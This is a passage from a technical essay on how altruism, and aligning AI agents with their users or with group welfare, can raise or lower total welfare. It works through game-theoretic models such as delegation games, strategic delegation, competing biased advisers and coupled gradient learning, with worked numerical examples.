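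In Becker's case the timing has to be the other way round. Suppose a parent has 100, a child has 20, and the parent likes to even out their incomes. The child can do something that gains him 2 and costs the parent 5. If the parent shares the money afterwards, the child refrains, because acting would leave him with 58.5 (half of 117) instead of 60 (half of 120). If the parent hands over the money first, the child takes the extra 2. Becker did not discuss the order of moves. According to Dijkstra, Hirshleifer was the first to point out that it matters, and he used the example of *King Lear*, in which a father gives away everything too early.

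Dijkstra works out exactly when each order lets the altruist reach her ideal outcome, however she weighs her own payoff against other people's:

- **Acting first** works if and only if, at the ideal outcome, a small change in what a selfish agent does has no net effect on anyone else. The recipient's work meets this condition because it affects only himself. The child's behaviour doesn't, because it costs the parent 5.
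- **Acting last** works if and only if the selfish agents can't change the price of helping them. The price is what the altruist gives up for each point that the other agent gains.

A dollar for the child costs the parent a dollar whatever the child does, but the recipient can lower the price of helping him by earning less. With a gift of 4 dollars and earnings of 6, one more dollar is worth 1 point to him. With the same gift and no earnings, it is worth 1.6 points, so giving him a point costs about 0.63 dollars instead of 1.

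Many situations meet neither condition, and then neither order lets the altruist fully reach her ideal. Dijkstra suggests treating a government that maximises welfare as the altruist and its citizens as the selfish agents. An AI agent that serves everyone could likewise be treated as the altruist among agents that serve only their own users. But missing the ideal is a weaker failure than a welfare reversal, and the conditions don't determine whether the altruist does worse than a selfish agent in the same position.

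### Threats that an altruist won't carry out

Bernheim and Stark (1988) also study families in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, asking whether altruists do worse than others. They argue that altruism invites exploitation and makes agreements hard to enforce, because an altruist may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal.

Exploitation can do harm even when the altruist prevents it because, as *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* points out, the altruist may do something undesirable to discourage it. For example, the Samaritan who gives last might pay a bank 2 to lock the money away. The recipient would then earn 7.5, as if nobody cared about him, and the total would be 5.5 after the fee. That is better than 5 but worse than the total of 7.5 with a selfish Samaritan, who doesn't need to pay the fee.

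The difficulty with punishment can arise from a single agreement between two agents. Agent 2 can keep or break the agreement. If agent 2 breaks it, agent 1 can end the partnership or continue it.

| What happens | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 keeps the agreement | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 2 breaks it, agent 1 ends the partnership | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Agent 2 breaks it, agent 1 carries on | 2 | 7 | 9 |

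If agent 2 broke the agreement, a selfish agent 1 would end the partnership, since it would get 3 by ending it and only 2 by continuing. Agent 2 therefore keeps the agreement, and the total payoff is 10. If agent 1 maximises the total instead, it would continue after a breach, since the total would be 9 rather than 6. Agent 2 therefore breaks the agreement, and the total falls to 9. A little altruism is enough to cause this, because agent 1 stops punishing breaches once it gives agent 2's payoff more than a quarter of the weight it gives its own.

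As in the supply game, agent 1 is choosing correctly given what agent 2 has done. The threat worked only because agent 1 didn't care about the damage it would do.

Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, calls this the *willingness effect*. He also describes a *severity effect*, in which some punishments hurt altruists less (a fine is less painful to someone who is glad that others will get the money). His *temptation effect* works in the opposite direction, since altruists have less desire to harm others.

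When agents deal with each other repeatedly, altruism can make cooperation easier or harder to sustain. Suppose that an agent gains $g$ once by cheating, after which cooperation ends and it loses $L$ in every later round. It will cooperate if its *discount factor*, the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one, is at least $g/(g+L)$. Altruism lowers $g$, but it can also lower $L$, because altruists treat each other fairly well even without an agreement. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain if $L$ falls by a larger proportion than $g$. For example, if $g$ falls from 4 to 2 while $L$ falls from 10 to 2.5, the required discount factor rises from 0.29 to 0.44, so selfish agents with a discount factor of 0.35 would cooperate but altruists wouldn't. *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* credits Bernheim and Stark with showing that altruism can narrow the range of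 discount factors that sustain cooperation.

Altruism doesn't always make cooperation harder to sustain. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where the punishment for cheating is mutual defection, selfish agents need a discount factor of at least 1/3 to keep cooperating. If both agents give the other's payoff a weight of 0.2, they need only 1/7. Altruism this weak doesn't change what they would do without an agreement, so the punishment keeps most of its force while cheating becomes less tempting. Cooperation becomes harder to sustain when altruism makes the outcome without an agreement much less bad, because the punishment is then weaker.

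In *The Limits to Altruism*, Povey (2014) argues that too much altruism is socially harmful for quite general reasons, based on a model in which people punish one another in sequence. He doesn't conclude that selfishness would be better. Courts and police can force selfish people to behave, but somebody has to set up and run those institutions for the common good, and compulsion can't fully explain why anyone does that.

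Other agents may also reward an altruist if they can recognise one. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, Salahshour and Couzin (2025) study agents that give a weight $\delta$ to the other's payoff and $1-\delta$ to their own, and know each other's weights. The payoff is $R$ when both cooperate, $P$ when both defect, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. An agent is willing to cooperate with a cooperator if $\delta$ is above $(T-R)/(T-S)$, and it cooperates even with a defector if $\delta$ is above $(P-S)/(T-S)$.

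With $T=5$, $R=4.5$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2. Two agents at 0.15 may both cooperate, for a total of 9, or both defect, for a total of 2. If one of them rises to 0.3, it cooperates whatever the other does. The other's best response is then to cooperate too, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome left. If the other agent is completely selfish, the same change raises the total from 2 to 5, but the altruist gets 0.

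In Salahshour and Couzin's simulations, agents with higher payoffs have more offspring. Cooperation spreads when moderate altruists withhold it from selfish agents, and more altruistic agents receive more cooperation. That result depends heavily on every agent knowing how altruistic the others are.

### AI agents that help everyone

Several researchers have used evolutionary models to ask whether AI agents should help people unconditionally. In these models, people copy others who seem to be doing well rather than reasoning about the best response.

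Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, put AI agents into a human population that plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by $c$ and raises the other player's by $b$. *Samaritan* AI agents help everyone. *Discriminatory* agents help only those who help, and in the model they can always tell who does. From time to time, a person compares payoffs with a randomly chosen person or AI agent and may copy that player's behaviour. The *intensity of selection*, $\beta$, measures how strongly the difference in payoffs affects that decision. At $\beta=0$ people copy at random, and at high values they nearly always copy whoever is doing better.

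A Samaritan sets an example that people can copy, but it gives them no incentive to help because it helps selfish people too. A discriminatory agent creates that incentive, but it sets no example because it always does what the person it meets is doing.

For a very large population, Booker and colleagues' equations imply that everyone ends up helping if Samaritans make up more than $1-e^{-\beta c}$ of the population, or if discriminatory agents make up more than $c/b$. Samaritans are therefore better when people pay little attention to payoffs. The table uses $b=2$ and $c=1$.

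| Intensity of selection $\beta$ | Share of Samaritans needed | Share of discriminatory agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 50% |

Small populations favour Samaritans somewhat more, because chance plays a larger part. In Booker and colleagues' model with 100 people, the same payoffs and $\beta=0.1$, four Samaritans are enough to keep people helping more than 99% of the time, whereas discriminatory agents must outnumber the people before helping becomes the more common behaviour. Samaritans keep their advantage until $\beta$ reaches about 1.4. At $\beta=5$ it would take more than 5,000 of them. In simulations where people interact only with their neighbours in a network, Samaritans similarly did well at low intensities but barely prevented complete defection at high ones.

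More cooperation does not always mean more welfare. In a population of 100 people and 150 AI agents at $\beta=5$, everyone helps when the agents are discriminatory, and each person gains 1 per encounter on average. With Samaritans, only the AI agents help, yet each person gains 1.2, because people receive a great deal of help and give none. If the AI agents can help without loss to anyone, people are better off with Samaritans. If the agents instead act for other people, who lose when their agent gives help and gain when it receives help, the total gain is more than two and a half times as large with discriminatory agents, so replacing them with Samaritans would be a welfare reversal.

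Strictness also beats generosity in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the *ultimatum game*. A proposer offers to share a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and receivers either accept any offer or insist on half. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who copy only others in the same role.

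AI receivers that insist on half are much more effective than AI proposers that always offer it. A single strict receiver is enough to make both groups of people fair when selection is weak ($\beta=0.1$), but about 58 are needed when it is very strong ($\beta=100$). Generous proposers alone have no effect under such strong selection. They give as much to a receiver who would accept anything as to one who insists on half, so receivers have no reason to insist, and human proposers can keep offering 10%. AI proposers that offer half only to receivers who insist on it provide that reason, and they work better than either unconditional type, especially under strong selection.

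Generous proposers achieve nothing alone, but they can replace strict receivers once enough other agents are strict. At $\beta=100$, Song and colleagues found that 20 strict receivers and 38 generous proposers achieve the same as 58 strict receivers.

The benefit here is a fairer division. If welfare is the sum of payoffs, strict receivers can only lower it, because an accepted offer of 10% shares out as much money as one of 50%, and every rejection wastes the whole sum. The case for them therefore depends on giving some weight to equality.

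## Aligning an agent with the person it serves

Most alignment work tries to make an AI system do what its user or developer wants, not to make it serve everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, aligning an agent more closely with its user lowered total welfare because the two users' interests conflicted. A developer can't see that conflict by looking at one agent and one user.

### Measuring alignment in a delegation game

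Sourbut and colleagues study *delegation games*, in which each person hands every decision to one agent, and they define measures for what can go wrong. *Individual alignment* compares an agent's objective with its own user's payoffs. Different numbers can express the same preferences (doubling every score changes nothing about what an agent chooses), so they first subtract the average score and divide by the overall size of what remains. If $\tilde v_i$ and $\tilde u_i$ are the person's payoffs and the agent's objective after this rescaling, individual alignment is

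$$IA_i = 1-\tfrac12\,\lVert \tilde v_i-\tilde u_i\rVert .$$

The bars stand for a distance, which in the experiments is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all outcomes. The measure is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.

*Collective alignment* compares the agents with each other. It measures how far each agent's objective is from that of an imaginary agent that serves the whole group:

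$$CA = 1-\sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}\,\lVert \mu-\tilde u_i\rVert .$$

Here $m_i$ is the size of agent $i$'s objective before rescaling, so agents with more at stake count for more, and $\mu$ is the group's combined objective on the same scale.

Two other measures describe competence. *Individual capability* is high if an agent gets most of what it could get, given what the others do. *Collective capability*, written $\kappa$ below, is 0 if the agents do no better than their worst equilibrium and 1 if they reach the best possible total by their own objectives.

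Two agents that are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their own users can still leave both users with almost nothing. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each user gets 100 points if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its user gets 101 and the other user gets 0. Each agent does better for its user by defecting, whatever the other agent does, so both defect. Each user then gets 1 point instead of 100, a loss of 99 points on a scale from 0 to 101.

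Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be just as large when the agents' objectives nearly coincide. The traveller's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, is an example. Two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100, and both users get the lower number. If the numbers differ, the user whose agent named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Both users mostly want the lower number to be high, and by the formula above collective alignment is about 0.92. But if the other agent names any number above 2, an agent does best for its user by naming one less. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to name 2, which gives each user 2 when they could have had 100 each.

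### A better bound and a worse outcome

The main theorem in Sourbut and colleagues' paper limits how far the people's welfare can fall below the best possible. Suppose that the agents make no individual mistakes and that their objectives are on the same scale as their users' payoffs. The total loss is then at most

$$4K\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-IA_i)\;+\;(1-\kappa)\,(U_{\text{best}}-U_{\text{eq}}).$$

In the first part, $\hat m_i$ is the size of person $i$'s payoffs and $K$ is a constant that depends on the choice of distance ($K = 1$ for the distance above). In the second part, $U_{\text{best}}$ is the highest total the agents could reach, as measured by their own objectives, and $U_{\text{eq}}$ is the total at their worst equilibrium. The full theorem adds terms for individual mistakes and for agents whose objectives give people the wrong relative weights.

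Aligning an individual agent better shrinks the first part, but it also changes the second, because changing an agent's objective changes the game that the agents play. The original prisoner's dilemma shows both effects. Suppose agent 1 was mistakenly maximising the *other* person's payoff, and its developer fixes this.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's alignment with its user | 0.11 | 1 |
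| Collective alignment of the two agents | 1 | 0.11 |
| Largest total loss the theorem allows | 11.3 | 4 |
| Actual total loss | 2 | 4 |

Before the repair, both agents worked for the same person, so they had no conflict. The repair makes agent 1 work for the right user, so the conflict between the users becomes part of the game. The loss doubles, even though the limit on it falls by almost two thirds.

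Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied one of the four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. At each setting they generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each and recorded the people's mean welfare, which rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in small games. The pattern held in games with up to about 1,000 outcomes, though the theorem's limits became looser.

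These averages can't rule out reversals. If a repair raised welfare by 3 in nine out of ten games and lowered it by 5 in the other, the average would still rise by 2.2. The simulations also drew new games at every setting, so they never compared the same game before and after a repair.

Holding collective capability at 0.9 matters even more, because it assumes that the agents will get close to the best total as measured by their own objectives. In the repaired prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation would meet that standard. The repair would then appear to raise the total from 4 to 6, although it lowers the total from 4 to 2 when both agents play their best responses. So the simulations support aligning agents with their users if the agents also cooperate well, but provide little evidence about agents that don't.

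### When a user gains from a misaligned agent

Aligning an agent more closely with its user helped that user in the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't always. In the 1980s economists worked out why a company's owner might hire a manager who doesn't care only about profit, an idea known as *strategic delegation*. John Vickers showed in 1985 that a firm can gain from this because its rivals respond to the manager it has chosen.

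*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) analyses the contracts that competing owners would write for their managers. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than it adds to profit. The manager overproduces, and rivals cut back. Delegation commits the owner to the higher output, since an owner who set output directly would be tempted to return to the profit-maximising quantity.

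AI agents let anyone who can type a number into a form make the same move. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies users who report their costs or preferences to a learning agent, which plays a game many times on their behalf. The agents minimise regret, measured against the best single choice over the whole run. They don't try to influence one another, and in the games studied their average play approaches the equilibrium for the *reported* numbers.

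In the running example, two firms sell the same product. If they produce $Q$ million units in total, the price is $1-Q$ dollars. Each unit actually costs 50 cents to make. When the firms report costs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ dollars, agent 1 produces $(1+x_2-2x_1)/3$ million units, so lowering $x_1$ raises agent 1's output and reduces agent 2's. The table also shows buyers' gain, which is the product's value to them minus the price they pay. All amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars.

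| Cost reported by firm 1 / firm 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50¢ / 50¢ (both honest) | 27.8 | 27.8 | 55.6 | 111.1 |
| 37.5¢ / 50¢ | 31.3 | 15.6 | 70.3 | 117.2 |
| 40¢ / 40¢ | 20.0 | 20.0 | 80.0 | 120.0 |
| 50¢ / 40¢ | 17.8 | 31.1 | 67.2 | 116.1 |

If firm 2 is honest, firm 1 does best by claiming a cost of 37.5 cents. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and in the only equilibrium both claim 40 cents. Each then earns less than if both had been honest, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

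Suppose both agents are using the wrong figure of 40 cents, and firm 1's developer corrects it in firm 1's agent. That agent's objective now matches its user's true profit exactly, but the user's profit falls from 20.0 to 17.8. The total also falls, from 120.0 to 116.1, and correcting the other agent lowers it again, to 111.1. This is a welfare reversal in which even the user whose agent was corrected first loses.

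That verdict depends on including the buyers in welfare. With only two sellers, output is too low, and the agents' mistaken costs partly offset this by raising it. If welfare meant the two firms' profits alone, the same two corrections would raise it from 40.0 to 48.9 and then to 55.6. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in two-firm markets of this type, the users' misreports never lead to a higher price than honest reports would.

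The effect reverses when firms compete on price. Fershtman and Judd find that owners then give managers less than the marginal profit from extra sales. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, concludes that the incentives owners choose push the market towards collusion under price competition and towards perfect competition under quantity competition. A developer would therefore need to know which kind of competition a pricing agent faced to judge whether correcting it would help the public.

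The users' misreports don't always change their final payoffs. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a guessing game between users with opposed interests, honest reports give the users average payoffs of 1/5 and 1/3. If only the first user misreports, that user can get 1/3. But once both have settled on the misreports that suit them best, their payoffs return to what honest reports gave them. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens in every two-by-two game of this type. In another of their examples, one user has a strategy that is best whatever the other does, and both users end up better off than with honest reports.

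Auctions give a practical example. In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a person bidding directly has no reason to bid anything but their true value. Kolumbus and Nisan report from a companion paper that when learning agents do the bidding, users gain by giving their agents false values. In first-price auctions, people bidding directly bid below their true value, but users of learning agents prefer to tell their agents the truth.

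### Advisers whose biases cancel

An agent that only gives advice can cause a similar problem. Suppose a user averages the estimates of two advisers, one always 10 too high and the other always 10 too low, so the average is exactly right. If a developer then corrects only the first adviser, the average becomes 5 too low.

The user can bring the error back to 0 by putting all the weight on the corrected adviser, but must know which adviser changed. The error reaches 0 only because the corrected adviser is now exact. Real advisers also make random errors, which averaging two estimates reduces. If each estimate also has an independent random error of typically 10, the user's typical error is 7.1 before the correction and 8.7 after it. The best new weights (two thirds on the corrected adviser, one third on the other) reduce this only to 8.2. To get back to 7.1, the user would have to know the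 remaining adviser's bias and subtract it before averaging.

These advisers don't care what the user does with their advice. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask what happens when they do. A user has to choose an action without knowing the state of the world, and several AI providers have relevant information. Each provider has its own objective $U_i$, which depends on the user's action $a$ and the state $y$. None of them needs to be close to the user's objective $u$, but some weighted mix of them must be. There have to be weights $w_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

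$$\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

In their example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by drug companies. Each model promotes good treatment but is biased towards its sponsor's drugs. If every company sponsors a model, these biases can cancel out when averaged across the models.

The providers fix how their models will converse, and the user tests the models and then uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose the user did worse than that. Any provider could then win the user over by offering what a perfectly aligned model would offer. In an equilibrium, no provider would gain from this switch by its own objective, so the weighted mix of their objectives wouldn't increase either. Because the mix is within $\varepsilon$ of the user's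 objective both before and after the switch, the user could gain at most $2\varepsilon$, which contradicts the assumption.

A similar guarantee holds for a user who consults all the models at once, if the user would act the same way whichever provider supplied the decisive information.

Correcting one provider can't weaken this guarantee if the correction moves its whole objective straight towards the user's. The provider's bias then shrinks evenly, and giving it a larger weight in the mix restores the balance. A partial correction is riskier. Suppose one medical model overvalues drug A by 10 points and drug B by 5, a second undervalues both by the same amounts, and both value giving no drug correctly. An equal mix matches the doctor's objective exactly. If a developer removes only the first model's bias about drug A, the closest mix is off by 2.5 points, and the guarantee drops by 5. (The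 doctor may still do better than the guarantee.)

Opposite biases aren't enough without competition between the agents. In a courtroom example from Collina and colleagues, two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the defence lawyer an acquittal, and their objectives add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer acts as if the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer identifies only half of the guilty defendants and describes the rest as innocent. The judge then acquits half of the guilty and gets an average payoff of 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

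### How often does a mix come close?

Collina and colleagues tested the central condition with language models. They used GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, to rate 1,000 ethical scenarios, and treated those ratings as the user's. They reworded the same instructions in 100 ways, and each version stood in for an imperfectly aligned system. The best weighted mix of these systems had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single system. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was 71% for weights that add up to 1.

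A plain average did much worse than the best weighted mix, and on the films it did worse than the best single system. A user therefore couldn't get these results by averaging many models' answers, though the theorem doesn't require the user to know the weights.

This is encouraging but weak evidence about real providers. The 100 systems were one model given differently worded instructions, so they probably shared many errors. Companies with commercial interests may share others. If every provider wants users to spend more time online, no mix of their objectives will remove that preference. The experiment also measured average error, while the theorem as stated limits the error for every action and state.

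A second set of experiments computed equilibria in small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees and usually better, and adding a second provider often brought a large gain. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised. It assumes that providers reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game and that the user draws the right conclusions from all of the models' reports. The guarantee also covers only the user, so it does not protect the neighbours of a firm that gets perfect advice on how to pollute cheaply.

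### Helping someone choose from a list

Even with one user and one algorithm, closer agreement between them can lead to worse choices. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm that narrows a long list to a few options, from which a person picks. The person sometimes misjudges their own true preferences.

In one example, Alice chooses among three routes, and her true order of preference is 1, 2, 3. One time in ten, she mistakenly thinks route 2 is better than route 1. A navigation app that uses her true ranking shows her routes 1 and 2, and she picks the best route 90% of the time, no more often than without help. An app that wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2 shows her routes 1 and 3, and she always picks the best route.

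Song, Shahkar and colleagues prove that when only the best option has any value, the most helpful ranking puts that option first and all the others in reverse order, so the user sees the best option next to ones that are hard to confuse with it. The worst ranking puts the best option last and keeps the others in order. More generally, disagreement about the least valuable options helps, while ranking the best option too low does harm. If several options are nearly as good as the best, or the user's judgement is very poor, misalignment tends to do harm.

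In this result, "aligned" means only that the algorithm ranks the options as the person truly would. If the app's goal were to get Alice onto the best route, it would deliberately show her routes 1 and 3. Training an assistant to copy its user's preferences therefore doesn't guarantee that its help will be as good as possible, but the result isn't an argument against giving the assistant the right goal.

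With many users, one algorithm can't match everybody. Song, Shahkar and colleagues show that an algorithm can maximise total welfare without randomising its suggestions, but it may leave a minority worse off than if they had chosen without help. In some cases, only an algorithm that randomises can benefit every type of user.

### Giving each agent a share of the group's welfare

One response to all these problems is to stop aligning agents with their users alone. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, propose that each agent should weigh its own task against the average welfare of the group whenever it picks an action. If $R_i$ is agent $i$'s own score and $W$ the sum of all $n$ agents' scores, the agent maximises

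$$(1-\lambda)\,R_i+\lambda\,\frac{W}{n}.$$

They analyse agents that share a resource with capacity $C$, such as a limit on requests to an online service. Agent $i$ demands $x_i$, and total demand is $X$. Above capacity, everyone pays an equal part of a penalty:

$$R_i=x_i-\frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\,X-C).$$

Once the resource is overloaded, one more unit of demand changes the agent's own score by $1-\beta/n$, which is positive if $\beta<n$. It changes the group's average by $(1-\beta)/n$, which is negative if $\beta>1$. The agent stops wanting more when the weighted sum of the two is zero or less, which requires

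$$\lambda\ge\frac{n-\beta}{n-1}.$$

The threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.85 with five agents and $\beta=1.6$. It drops to 0.5 with a harsher penalty of $\beta=3$. With 100 agents and $\beta=1.6$ it is above 0.99, because each agent bears so little of the damage it does. In this model, a weight below the threshold has no effect on an overloaded system, so a developer who raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.8 in the first case would see no improvement.

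Mumcu and Yilmaz ran simulations with five small language models, and overload fell sharply as $\lambda$ approached the predicted values. The test was limited because a formula scored the candidate actions and made the final choice. The formula's private score also left out the agent's own part of the penalty, so the exact turning point depended on how the two scores were scaled as well as on $n$ and $\beta$. Mumcu and Yilmaz note that the method needs a good estimate of group welfare, which is harder to get in open-ended work. They also note that their analysis gives every agent the same role.

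The same model shows what happens if developers convert agents one at a time. Suppose there are five agents, capacity is 20, $\beta$ is 1.6 and no agent can demand more than 10. Selfish agents demand the maximum, and converted agents have a weight of 0.9.

| Converted agents | Total demand | Payoff to each converted agent's user | Payoff to each other user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | – | 0.4 | 2 |
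| 1 | 40 | −6.4 | 3.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | −3.2 | 6.8 | 14 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Each conversion raises the total by 6. The effect doesn't reverse here because the selfish agents already take as much as they can, so they can't respond by taking more. But the first user to accept a converted agent goes from 0.4 to −6.4, while each of the others gains 3.2, so a user who was free to choose would switch the group weight off.

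## When agents learn from one another

The examples so far have mostly moved directly from one equilibrium to the next, as if every agent could work out its best response immediately. AI agents often have to find their best responses by trial and error while the other agents are doing the same. In this *coupled learning*, each agent learns partly from the others' behaviour.

In *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing*, Tao, Baxter and Weaver (2025) describe a harmless case from work they did around 2001. Router A can send packets to C directly or, more quickly, through B. At first B forwards half of these packets the wrong way, so A learns to avoid it. Once B has learned the right link, what A learned is out of date, and A learns to use B.

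Both routers had the same objective, and they ended up with the best routes. When agents have different objectives, changing one agent's objective can affect whether learning converges, what outcome it converges to, and how much welfare the agents lose while learning.

### The equilibrium stays put and learning runs away

Many AI systems learn by changing their behaviour a little at a time in whichever direction improves their score fastest. Let agent 1 control a number $x$ and agent 2 a number $y$, which are the distances of two settings from their ideal values. The payoffs to their users, and the sum of the two, are

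$$u_1=-\tfrac12x^2+xy-\tfrac14y^2,\qquad u_2=-\tfrac12y^2-2xy,\qquad W=-\tfrac12x^2-xy-\tfrac34y^2.$$

Welfare is highest at $x=y=0$, where it equals 0. Each agent moves its own number at a speed equal to the slope of its own objective, treating the other number as fixed. If both agents are selfish, $x$ changes at the rate $-x+y$ and $y$ at the rate $-2x-y$. If agent 1 follows welfare instead, $x$ changes at the rate $-x-y$. If agent 2 follows welfare, $y$ changes at the rate $-x-\tfrac32y$. The coefficients form a matrix for each of the four cases:

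$$M_{\text{neither}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{1 only}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$M_{\text{2 only}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\-1&-\tfrac32\end{pmatrix}\qquad M_{\text{both}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&-\tfrac32\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of each matrix are the rates at which a disturbance grows or fades. If their real parts are all negative, the agents return to $(0,0)$. If they also have imaginary parts, the agents circle that point on the way.

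| Who follows welfare | Growth rates | What learning does |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | $-1\pm\sqrt2\,i$ | spirals in to (0, 0) |
| Agent 1 only | $-1\pm\sqrt2$, or −2.41 and 0.41 | runs away |
| Agent 2 only | $-1.25\pm0.97\,i$ | spirals in to (0, 0) |
| Both agents | −0.22 and −2.28 | converges to (0, 0) |

In all four cases $(0,0)$ is the only equilibrium and the best possible outcome, so comparing equilibria would show no loss from changing agent 1's objective. But if anything nudges the agents away from $(0,0)$, they almost never return. The next table shows welfare over time, starting from $x=1$, $y=0$.

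| Time | Both selfish | Agent 1 follows welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 2 | −0.02 | −0.76 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −9.2 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −580 |

Welfare is higher at time 1 than at the start even in the bad case, so a short test might not reveal the problem.

Suppose $y$ is positive. A selfish agent 1 responds by raising $x$, which makes agent 2 lower $y$ again. If agent 1 follows welfare, it lowers $x$ instead, because this helps person 2 twice as much as it hurts person 1 through the $xy$ terms. The lower $x$ then gives agent 2 a reason to raise $y$, which leads agent 1 to lower $x$ further. Agent 1's selfishness had been preventing this runaway. Once the runaway is under way, person 1 loses about 1.3 points for every point that person 2 gains.

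When both agents follow welfare, this can't happen, because every small movement by either of them raises $W$.

Real settings usually have limits. If $x$ and $y$ can only range from −1 to 1, the runaway stops at $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, where welfare is −0.25. These equilibria didn't exist when both agents were selfish. The good equilibrium still exists, but learning no longer leads to it.

A partial change can also reduce welfare while the agents learn. As in the supply game, suppose agent 1 gives the other person's payoff a weight of $\lambda$. Learning converges as long as $\lambda$ is below 3/4, but it slows down near that limit. Starting from $x=1$, $y=0$, selfish agents accumulate a total welfare shortfall of 0.25 before they settle. With $\lambda=0.7$, the agents settle at the same point but accumulate a shortfall of 2.

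### A test for two learners

Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, work out when this kind of learning is stable for two agents that each control one number. Write the matrix as

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&b\\c&d\end{pmatrix},$$

where $b$ is the effect of agent 2's position on agent 1's movement and $c$ is the effect in the other direction. Learning returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance if and only if $a+d<0$ and $ad>bc$.

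At a normal equilibrium, each agent is at a peak of its own objective, so $a$ and $d$ are negative and $ad$ is positive. If $b$ and $c$ have opposite signs, one agent's response counteracts the other's, and the test is always met. If they have the same sign, the responses reinforce each other, and learning is unstable when $bc$ is larger than $ad$. In the example above, $ad$ is 1. Making agent 1 follow welfare flips the sign of $b$, which changes $bc$ from −2 to 2 and makes learning unstable.

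Making one agent learn more slowly would not prevent the runaway, though slowing agent 2 would delay it. Chasnov and colleagues prove that when each agent adjusts only one number, an equilibrium that is stable at one ratio of learning speeds is stable at every ratio. When agents adjust more than one number, the learning speeds can determine whether an equilibrium is stable.

Learning can also settle at a point that isn't an equilibrium, so equilibrium analysis would miss it. One agent may be at a minimum of its own objective, where any move it made alone would help it, while the other agent's responses keep pushing it back.

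### Play that never settles

Earlier, we discussed how good or bad the equilibria were in congestion games, some of which included altruists. When each player is large enough to affect the outcome, a congestion game may have no equilibrium, at least if players don't randomise.

The simplest example in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hoefer and Skopalik, 2018) has four players and two identical machines. A player waits 4 minutes if it has a machine to itself, 8 if two players share it, 9 if three do and 11 if all four do. Four selfish players split evenly between the machines and stay there, since switching would raise a player's wait from 8 minutes to 9. Their waits total 32 minutes.

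Now one player becomes an altruist that minimises the total wait. It moves to the other machine, which lowers the total from 32 minutes to 31, with three players waiting 9 minutes each and one waiting 4. But a selfish player on the crowded machine can then cut its wait from 9 minutes to 8 by moving away. That restores the even split and the total of 32, so the altruist moves again, and the cycle repeats forever.

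The altruist does no harm here, since the total is never higher than it was with four selfish players, but it does remove the stable outcome. This happens because the group mixes selfish and altruistic players. Hoefer and Skopalik note that a congestion game always has an equilibrium if the players are all selfish or all equally altruistic. Four full altruists, for example, would stop at the split of three and one.

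Hoefer and Skopalik prove that a group with any mixture of altruism levels always has an equilibrium if delays rise linearly with traffic. Players who take turns improving their own position always reach one, though it can take an exponential number of moves. If delays can rise with the square of the traffic, some networks have no equilibrium, and deciding whether a given network has one is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

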